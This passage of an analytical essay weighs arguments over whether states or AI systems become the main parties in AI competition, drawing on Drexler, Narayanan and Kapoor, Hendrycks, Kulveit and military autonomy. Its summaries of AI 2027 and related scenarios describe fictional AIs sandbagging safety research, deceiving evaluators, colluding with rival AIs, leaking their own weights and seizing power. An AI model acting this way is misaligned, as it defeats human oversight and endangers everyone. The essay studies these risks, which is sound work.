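So the critics have to be independent. Drexler says that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly. It becomes harder when many systems have different training and opposed roles, when they can communicate only through limited channels, and when a single defector can expose it. He adds that engineers have reasons to prefer this arrangement even without the risk of collusion, because varied critics catch more mistakes.

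Using different models as critics makes it less likely that all of them will miss a dangerous flaw. If each of five critics has an 80% chance of catching the flaw, and their errors are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss it once in five cases, even without colluding. An AI company has a reason to use its own best model in every role, so Drexler's safeguard may be harder to adopt in practice than he suggests.

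Another reply to Drexler's post points out that a system of well-behaved parts can still drift towards ends that nobody chose. Corporations and totalitarian regimes consist of many people in separate roles, and they can be notoriously hard to redirect. In his 2019 report, Drexler lists unintended agent-like behaviour among linked services as a risk that needs more study, and he accepts that no sharp line separates safe services from dangerous agents. His case against deliberate collusion is fairly strong, provided that the systems really differ. His answer to drift is much weaker, since every component might pass inspection while the organisation as a whole went wrong.

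### What customers have bought

Drexler's services picture has done well as a forecast. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. But Drexler had expected specialised systems, and developers instead built large language models that translate, write software and give medical advice. He has since acknowledged that these models make general agents easier to build than he thought. His later version relies on narrow roles, each of which he says a model of any capability could fill. This makes the limits on a role more important, because the model filling it may be able to do far more than the role requires.

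Language models also complicate the premise about selection. They learn from human writing how people who want to survive behave, even if their training never rewards survival. Drexler notes that models playing such characters have threatened their perceived enemies and talked of world conquest. Markets also select, because a product that customers find hard to give up will last longer, whatever its developers intended. Long assignments reward systems that overcome interruptions. Tests of model behaviour are needed to find out whether any of this produces lasting aims.

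The large agent teams of 2026 mostly support Drexler's argument. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Axiom Math describes a similar effort in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, in which dozens of agents under human direction spent 24 days turning a proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer could check. People chose these tasks, which were very hard and had a definite end. The teams also had an ideal critic, because the program that checks a formal proof cannot be persuaded or drawn into collusion, but no such program exists for checking a plan for a power grid or a war.

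Personal agents are evidence against his argument. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, a Fortune article of December 2026, describes OpenAI's Dots, which can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative through accounts that the user connects. The same system proposes, chooses and executes an action, and the user may look at the result only afterwards. An instruction such as "look after my inbox" also has no end date. Customers like such agents. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its Muse agent within about six weeks.

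Drexler can fairly reply that he never objected to single agents for small jobs. Users still set the general aim and can disconnect their accounts, so these agents remain instruments in the sense that matters here. But the market shows that people will readily merge the roles he separates when mistakes seem minor. His argument depends on companies and governments keeping those roles separate when mistakes are serious, even if a competitor saves time by merging them. The hardest case is an agent instructed to make as much money as it can, and Drexler accepts that people may well build one.

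### A unified agent, or a user far ahead

Somebody may also build a powerful general agent out of ambition or curiosity. Drexler thinks this is likely unless people actively prevent it, and he admits that advanced services would make it easier. But he argues that services of similar ability will, or at least could, exist first, and that defenders can use them to find weaknesses, watch for threats and strengthen physical security. A new agent would then face a prepared world with far greater resources than its own. Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from "superpowers", which an actor has only if everyone else lacks them.

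This is a good answer to stories in which one brilliant machine appears among helpless people. It is less convincing as a prediction, because services can exist for years before governments use them for defence, and some attacks may take far fewer resources than protecting against them. Drexler says that his short analysis raises more questions than he can explore in it.

The same reply fails if one user of AI services gets far ahead of the rest. Imagine that a country secretly develops a chip that runs AI models at a hundredth of the usual cost. Its AI planners, critics and executors could all work as Drexler proposes while the country overpowered every rival. Drexler grants that automated research could give one user a decisive strategic advantage. AI would still be an instrument in that case, as he claims it can be, but one human party would control it, and agency architectures do nothing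 to prevent that.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge, but for a different reason. Their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

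Their argument rests on the delay between a discovery and its effects. In slides on the same work, Narayanan separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the spread of those products through society. A high test score belongs to the invention stage and doesn't show that a product is useful. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign whole buildings and ways of working around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to trail capability by decades in fields where errors are dangerous, as organisations adapt and regulators demand evidence. That would give people time to learn how to supervise AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to make up a growing share of human work. In their companion guide of September 2025, they stress that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

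Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Drexler most sharply about how capable AI will become. Drexler plans for superintelligent-level services and expects AI to bypass slow institutions, often by replacing a whole process instead of improving its parts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that people stay in charge because AI has limits and spreads slowly, whereas Drexler relies on people organising it well. Rapid progress is therefore a bigger problem for their argument than for his.

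AI progressed rapidly in 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, with the company's AI model Claude. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction is now close to failing. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that includes both people and AI systems. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a separate comparison, found ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems in a statistical tie.

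Adoption fits their account better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. When Utah let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions, it restricted the system to a short list of topical treatments and had a physician approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. But the personal agents spread within weeks, as products often do when they need no regulator's permission. Slow early adoption also does not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies, as oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology*.

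The argument faces a more serious difficulty in competition between states and companies. A laboratory that uses AI to build better AI needs no customers and can adopt its own system on the day it finishes training. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference. Hospitals and courts could take 20 years to adopt AI, but their slowness would protect people mainly in matters those institutions influence, and a few laboratories and armed forces could change the balance of power in the meantime.

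### Why human parties might cooperate

If AI remains an instrument, its owners still have to decide whether to use it against one another. Drexler (2025) argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that they have strong reasons not to. He says that no state can be justifiably confident of winning, because governments do not know what the next AI systems will do, what their rivals have built or stolen, or whether an advantage in the laboratory would survive a war. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when investigators discovered it in 2023. Certainty could be worse than uncertainty, because a nuclear power that saw itself losing might attack before it was too late.

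This argument is a sound warning against betting everything on victory, but a weaker reason to stop competing. A government that cannot rule out a rival's secret breakthrough also has reason to keep its own programme running. Drexler allows for this, and thinks states could keep competing for some time and turn to cooperation late, once the dangers and opportunities are clearer.

Abundance supplies the positive motive. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, supposes that AI multiplies total resources a thousandfold and that each doubling of a party's wealth is worth the same to it. Let two parties start with half each, and let the total grow by a factor of $G$. An equal split then gains each of them $\ln G$, while a party that seizes nine tenths gains $\ln(1.8G)$. If a failed attempt destroys the growth and leaves the aggressor where it started, aggression pays only when its chance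 of success exceeds

$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln(1.8G)}.$$

For growth of 50% this is about 41%. For thousandfold growth it is about 92%.

The result depends on how much a failed aggressor loses. If it still ends up with a tenth of the enlarged total, aggression is worthwhile above a 73% chance of success, however large $G$ is. Abundance therefore deters aggression only when fighting puts the growth itself at risk. Drexler thinks it would, since a conflict between AI powers could end in global destruction. He also notes that most people care less about doubling a vast fortune than about doubling an ordinary income, which would strengthen his case.

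Drexler concedes that states' desire for power over others remains a problem and that abundance alone does not make anyone secure. He proposes that rivals verify particular facts about each other's weapons without revealing other secrets, and that they use AI's productive capacity to build defences on a scale that makes attack pointless. Governments could begin with joint work on verification methods and safety standards, and would lose little by it even if they never reached the larger bargain. The defences pose a harder problem, because a shield against missiles would also weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent.

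## The argument that autonomous AI systems will become the parties

Drexler accepts that somebody may build a powerful AI system with lasting aims of its own. Other researchers think developers are already on course to build such a system, and that nobody could stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this argument at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The best-known current version is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

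On this view, it makes no difference which country wins the race. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a "suicide race", according to Mindplex's hostile review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025). *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly says that if the United States races ahead with a misaligned system, "the AI would win", rather than the United States or China.

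### The takeover argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are better than people at strategy, including planning, persuasion and the design of weapons.
2. Training does not reliably give those systems the aims their developers intend.
3. Almost any lasting aim makes resources and survival useful.
4. Such systems can outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop them.

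An AI system counts as a party if it pursues its own aims and can do enough damage that governments must bargain with it, even if it would probably lose a war. The argument therefore needs the fourth premise only to show that the system would win.

The best objection to the premise about strategy is that AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check a strategy this way, and a general finds out whether a plan was good only once, usually too late. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions even in mathematics. Patel replies that AI research is largely checkable, because researchers can test whether a new training method improves a model. AI systems could automate that research first, then build successors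 that learn the skills that are harder to check. This is a good reason to expect the premise to come true eventually, but a weaker reason to expect it by any particular date.

The premise about training starts from the fact that developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims in code. Quite different aims can produce the same score. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might go wrong. In its scenario, a model first learns to act as a helpful and honest assistant. Long training on hard tasks then rewards results, so its idea of honesty comes to allow convenient exceptions. It gathers information and flatters people at first because this helps with its tasks, but these habits gradually become aims in themselves. Eventually it learns what its evaluators want to see, and further training improves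 how it appears to them without changing its aims.

One objection is that current models mostly behave decently. They have learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and developers correct faults with each new version. The usual reply is that a clever system with bad aims would also behave well whenever it suspected a test. If an honest system always passes a test and a deceptive one passes it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimated chance of deception only from 50% to about 47%. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions before the real descent. Good behaviour is still some evidence of good aims, and many varied tests could provide strong evidence if a deceptive system could not recognise them all.

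The third premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever a system's goal, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps that goal, improves its abilities and acquires resources. Drexler accepts this for open-ended goals. Bostrom named the idea, building on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and paired it with the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a brilliant system might have a trivial goal. To see why survival usually helps, suppose a system's future has ten possible outcomes. One is that somebody switches it off now, and it can reach the other nine only by staying on. If its preferred outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, it has a reason to stay on in nine cases out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

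Those results concern perfect decision-makers with aims drawn more or less at random. Trained systems are imperfect, and developers try hard to give them particular aims. Power can also be useful without being worth the trouble of seizing. Most people could use more money but never rob a bank. Defenders of the premise answer that bank robbers face police who outnumber them, while a system that expected to win would have nothing to fear, and until then would have good reason to obey. This is a fair answer, but it makes the premise hard to test, because obedience today is consistent both with a system that aims to obey and with one that is waiting until it expects to win.

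*AI 2027* describes a fictional model, Agent-4, whose individual copies don't mind being shut down because it happens every day. The collective of copies, however, tries to preserve itself and expand. Testing a single copy for self-preservation could therefore miss the collective's efforts to preserve itself.

The last of the four claims, that AI systems would win, is the least certain, because nobody knows which side's advantages would prevail. Lawfare lists it among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. People control the chips and power stations, and they would have their own AI systems to help them. Proponents reply that a patient system would not need to fight. In *AI 2027*, a later model gains power through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors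 think their plot would work even if the model were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist. AI Futures Project lists advantages on both sides. An aligned system has human help and can use the truth to prove its case, while a misaligned one can attack wherever attack is easier than defence, without asking permission.

Modest doubts about each premise add up. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 41%. At 60% each, the figure falls to about 13%. Many experts put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, but there is no record of similar events to check such estimates against.

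### Evolution without a takeover

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises understates the danger if there is another route to the same result. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the deterrence strategy described earlier, proposed one in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution needs only variation, a way of passing traits on, and a tendency for some variants to spread more than others, and he argues that AI meets all three conditions. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that perform best. Companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI may beat those that hold back. Over time, the systems in use will be those best at gaining influence, including by deceiving people or making themselves hard to remove. This could happen without any system planning it and without a single moment of takeover.

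Systems with even a small advantage can spread quickly. Suppose 1% of the systems in use are unusually hard for their owners to give up, and that each time owners review their systems, the ratio of these to the rest grows by a fifth. They would make up about half of all systems after 25 reviews, or just over two years if reviews are monthly, and about 99% after 50.

One objection is that people choose which AI systems to keep. Breeders turned wolves into friendlier dogs, and customers will presumably abandon an AI system that lies to them. But deception is hard to notice, and customers can't reject a system for lies they miss. A company may also keep a fast system that is hard to control to avoid falling behind a competitor. Hendrycks suggests changing these conditions by shaping the motives of AI systems, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation. Regulators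 could, for example, make hard-to-remove systems more expensive to own, which would reverse the trend in the calculation above.

The argument is a good reason to expect human influence to shrink, but it leaves open who the new party would be. A million systems that each gain a little influence need not have the same goals, any more than firms in a market do. A party in the sense used here would emerge only if some of the systems coordinated, or if one grew large enough to matter on its own.

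### How the machines bargain in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others, gives the clearest picture of AI systems as parties. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which surpasses every human AI researcher and is secretly working against the company. A weaker model finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves some of its safety research, as though Agent-4 had been doing it badly on purpose. The finding leaks to the press, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the system. The story then splits into two endings.

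In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 becomes indispensable to senior officials and makes sure they never see evidence against it. In 2028 China's DeepCent-2 recognises what its rival is doing, because it would do the same. The two systems have different aims but agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 warns the American military about terrifying Chinese weapons, while the Chinese systems make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries respond by giving their AI systems factories and weapons.

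In *AI 2027*, the two systems propose peace in 2029, and both governments agree to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it serves a compromise between the two systems' misaligned goals. The governments survive in name for about a year. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

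In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers isolate the copies of Agent-4 from one another, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. OpenBrain then develops models whose reasoning people can read, leading to Safer-4, a superintelligence that obeys the committee. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts this and offer to prove it, but the Chinese suspect a trick.

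DeepCent-2 then makes Safer-4 an offer without telling China's leaders. It admits that it doesn't care about China and wants computing power and resources in space. The two divide space roughly according to strength, so Safer-4 gets most of it. DeepCent-2 will even let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more. A public peace treaty hides the deal, and Consensus-1 will again enforce it. Safer-4 reports everything to the White House, while Beijing hears only about the public treaty. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the suppression of pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. The American government comes to dominate a world federation that uses the United Nations name.

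The parties differ between the two endings. In the first, the two AI systems bargain with each other and use both governments as instruments. In the second, an American committee, represented by an obedient AI system, bargains with an autonomous Chinese system. That system is supposed to negotiate for China's government, but betrays it before the government signs the treaty.

Kokotajlo has since called the second ending flawed, because Agent-4 accepts its shutdown without resisting. In the 2026 follow-up from AI Futures Project, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, allies itself with China's leading system and then releases its own weights on the internet. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, begin using it because they fear American domination. The allied systems put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they threaten war and settle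 for a deal. They receive three quarters of space, and the rest goes to a third system, Elara-3, on behalf of the United States and its allies. The American side is stronger but accepts the smaller share because it is more afraid of war. In this story, AI systems become parties even though they would probably lose a war.

The AI Futures Project has also published its preferred plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a verified agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The plan relies on governments being able to make such an agreement while they still control their AI systems.

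### Whether AI systems could keep a bargain

Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Marine Corps University Press article, opens with a story set in 2030. An American system persuades the country's leaders that only it can stop an attack by its Chinese counterpart, and on 27 May it takes over the nation's defences. Within 12 hours the Chinese system judges a threat to be almost certain and responds. Without striking any bargain, the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. People survive because the systems cannot directly harm them, but are left in seventeenth-century conditions, unsure who won. Zweibelson does not settle whose aims the systems serve. They might be like overzealous generals, which would still make them instruments, although nobody can stop them in time.

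The two kinds of story differ mainly over whether AI systems can make deals with one another and keep them. *AI 2027* and its follow-up assume that they can. This matters because, as the political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995, war destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two systems are competing for a prize worth 100, each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever won, and the stronger has a 70% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 55 on average to the stronger and 15 to the weaker, so both would do better with a 70–30 split.

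The split is hard to keep to. If the stronger system expects a 95% chance of winning next year, it can demand everything then, because the weaker system would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting. Knowing this, the weaker system may prefer to fight now. Rapid AI progress makes such shifts in power likely. Zweibelson's Chinese system acts similarly when its rival suddenly gains control of a nation's defences.

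Consensus-1 is meant to solve this problem. People cannot bind their successors, but AI systems might be able to design a successor built to enforce a treaty. In *AI 2027*, both sides gradually replace their chips with new ones that run only Consensus-1. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of its machines have been replaced, it must fight those machines as well as its opponent. Hiding data centres is also risky, because that side's own copy of Consensus-1 would search for them. The treaty does not depend on goodwill, which is the best reason to think that AI systems could make deals that governments cannot.

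The deal fails if the systems cannot build a successor with exactly the aims they agreed on. Human developers cannot do this today, which is why the systems in the story are misaligned. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that superhuman researchers will solve the problem, but even in the follow-up the AI systems are not entirely confident that they have succeeded. Each must also check that the other has not hidden a flaw in the shared design, which gives the better designer an advantage.

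An earlier obstacle is that a system that receives a secret offer cannot easily tell whether it comes from a rival or from its own developers, who may be testing its loyalty. If it answers, it could be shut down. The replacement chips also take months to manufacture, and people in both countries would have to cooperate throughout.

The follow-up's similar ending should not count as independent support. Its main author says he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after other endings he tried ran into problems, and he does not know whether this reflects something about the world or only a lack of imagination. Governments could use one AI system to expose or restrain another if the systems cannot make binding deals. If they can, a government relying on its own system to counter a rival's may find the two systems working together.

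### When this could happen

The dates in *AI 2027* were not meant to be exact. When it was published, it treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but the median forecasts behind it were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

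In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned the group's forecast to 2027 for AI that can replace a company's human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. The main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large below 4%. This is a reason to take short timelines seriously but not to trust the model's exact dates.

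Others published forecasts that month. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the view of Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

| Forecaster, November 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance, before 2028, of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks |
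| Kokotajlo | More than 50% chance, before 2029, of AI more competent than any human expert |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | One chance in three, within a year, of AI able to overthrow the government if nobody slows down |
| Erdil | About 20% chance, before 2029, of AI more competent than any human expert; median of 2040 for full automation |

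Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics did much to change his mind, because he thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and skill at combining known ideas. His forecast is not fully independent of the AI Futures Project's, because Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped him research and write the essay, and both forecasts cite METR's findings.

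Erdil doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own improvement for long with a fixed supply of computing power. In the discussion he put the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20%. Recent experience gives some reason to lean towards earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, except the heads of AI companies, who had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

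If Patel is right, AI systems will be capable enough to be parties by 2030, and a government writing a ten-year AI strategy now would need to plan for them as possible competitors. Erdil's estimates imply that states and companies will probably remain the main parties until 2030, although a 20% chance is high enough for any defence ministry to prepare for. Both forecasts concern what AI systems will be able to do, not whether they will act on aims of their own. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how well very powerful AI systems would treat people.

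## The argument that people will keep the titles while machines make the decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people gradually lose control to AI. Unlike takeover stories such as *AI 2027*, it doesn't require an AI system that works against its developers. Companies, armies and ministries hand one decision after another to AI, because those that do so outcompete those that don't. Each system may do roughly what its owner asks. People still hold elections, chair boards and sign orders, but they have little say over what happens.

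### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why modern institutions serve people tolerably well. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. The second is that institutions depend on people's labour, which the paper considers more important and easier to overlook, since nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. Farmers, shippers and baristas serve a coffee drinker in a rich country because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work instead, that money goes elsewhere by default, and sellers have less reason to care what she wants.

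States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Suppose, for illustration, that harsh rule makes a tenth of a country's workers emigrate or stop working. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxing work loses 8% of its revenue. A government that gets 5% from taxing work and the rest from AI companies loses 0.5%, which it can bear indefinitely, so it has less reason to avoid harsh rule.

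Culture has had a similar limit, because ideas spread only through human believers, and an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now also produce and pass on ideas, and some ideas may spread because machines handle them easily. Human culture could still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in these cultures have better tools and wider distribution than before, but the cultures remain marginal in their countries.

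According to the argument, competition pushes people to give up influence that most would presumably rather keep. A firm whose managers review every investment moves more slowly than one that lets an AI system invest. It also has higher costs, because human workers take years to train and come with payroll taxes and safety rules, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. A country that relies on human officers and planners risks falling behind one that doesn't. The shift speeds up because few people will spend ten years learning a job that they expect a machine may soon do, which leaves fewer people able to take the job back. In one simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse before AI has taken over every task, so early statistics could look reassuring.

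People with AI assistants will probably be the first to outcompete unaided workers. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of disempowerment in everyday AI use, suggests that people working with AI could win on efficiency even if their work reflected human values less faithfully than the work of people alone. Important work could then drift away from what people want, even though all of it still carried a person's name.

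The obvious remedies have drawbacks. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to its citizens, but they would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. It could also require human approval for important decisions, but the more money this rule cost companies, the harder they would try to avoid it, and a country that enforced it alone might fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

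Hendrycks's evolutionary argument concerned which AI systems would spread. In this view, competition also selects among states and companies, and those that survive are still the parties. A rival government would deal with the same embassy and president as before. But nobody inside the country would really be setting its aims, and the president's promises could be relied on only as far as he could influence the systems that ran it.

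### Whether the people at the top would lose power too

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everybody would. If AI replaces labour, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They can let AI systems invest for them without supervision and still keep the profits, so competition gives them no reason to let the systems own anything. Davidson also can't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and such a small group could probably agree to prevent it. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

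In reply, Kulveit asked why formal power should go on producing real power. Britain collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose forerunners go back to about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what customs people paid and could spend the proceeds. He now has almost no say in either, though the office still bears his title. Another participant in the discussion objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those two. The British example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it by centuries, but it is poor evidence that the power can be lost without a fight.

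Kulveit's second reply is stronger. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, much as career officials do, rather than whoever is in charge of it. Leaders would then end up approving whatever suited the institution. If the systems instead obeyed the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' aims. They might, but a minister would probably need the department's own systems to explain what to change.

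Truthful advice also helps only those who ask for it and act on it. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls, but he imposed them on Venezuela anyway. Davidson himself constructed a version of the argument that he found more convincing than he had expected, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them and companies gradually stop selling AI that delivers unwelcome news. The companies come to believe their own excuses for this, so even their owners lack a truthful adviser. Davidson still thinks that staff would have strong reasons to keep truthful models for internal use. That seems right for the head of an AI company, but less so for the finance minister of a country that rents its AI from abroad.

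Leaders might also see the danger and accept it. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a ruler who takes a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI take over afterwards. Each ruler who accepts such a deal makes it harder for the others to refuse, because a ruler who falls behind may lose his influence anyway.

Davidson raises a different objection, that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. If the AI is aligned and more competent than people, refusing its help could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This is a fair point, and it makes the amount of delegation a bad measure of lost control. A better measure is whether people can still recognise and reverse a bad decision.

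He adds that a gradual change leaves time to respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less optimistic about armed forces, where people may not detect small losses of control until they have given up their authority. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give institutions time to catch up.

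### Speed in war

Competition is sharpest between armed forces, because the slower side may be destroyed. There are three standard ways to describe a person's role in using an automated weapon:

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Proposes a target | Approves each attack | Software that lists targets for an officer |
| On the loop | Chooses and attacks targets | Watches, and can stop it | A warship's air defences in automatic mode |
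| Out of the loop | Chooses and attacks targets | Sets the mission beforehand but can't intervene in time | A drone that hunts for targets after losing its radio link |

Machines already fight on their own in a narrow area, air and missile defence. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, pointed out that countries have had automated defences of this kind since at least the 1980s. Once a warship's crew switches on the automatic mode, the system can detect and shoot down incoming missiles faster than any person could. Forces have seldom used these modes in combat, and there have been accidents, as in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries hit friendly forces.

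Scharre expects this area to grow over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones fight along an entire front. People might then resemble coaches, who can change the general plan but can't step in during play. Few officers want this, but competition pushes them towards it. Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, once asked what the United States should do if its competitors' machines make worse decisions but make them faster. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which automated forces on both sides escalate before anyone understands what is happening. Trading programs have caused sudden stock market crashes in a similar way, but war has no equivalent of an exchange that can suspend trading.

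None of this would make the machines a party to the competition, because a swarm that takes a hill is carrying out a general's order. Even in a flash war, both governments would lose control of events without any AI system gaining it. An army can use machines to carry out its orders much faster while still choosing every aim itself.

People risk losing the choice of aim when AI advises them on whether an attack has begun, which campaign to fight or when to stop. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was wrong because a real attack would have involved far more. In the same decade the Soviet Union used a system called VRYAN to predict a surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks. Its data were worthless, since KGB officers gained credit for sending reports whether or not there was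 anything to report. Scharre doubts that anyone could properly test a modern version, because there are no examples of the surprise attack it is supposed to predict. If it reported a 70% chance that missiles were about to launch, the president would keep the sole right to order a response, but he would have a few minutes and no way to check the figure.

### What the Pentagon has ordered

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, issued an AI strategy for his department. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day. Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ..." (Department of War, 2026).

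Hegseth therefore orders that the newest commercial models reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. New contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so suppliers can't impose stricter limits. A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible barriers. He also orders officials to measure how fast they deploy AI and how much people use it, but the public memo includes no measure of how well anyone supervises it.

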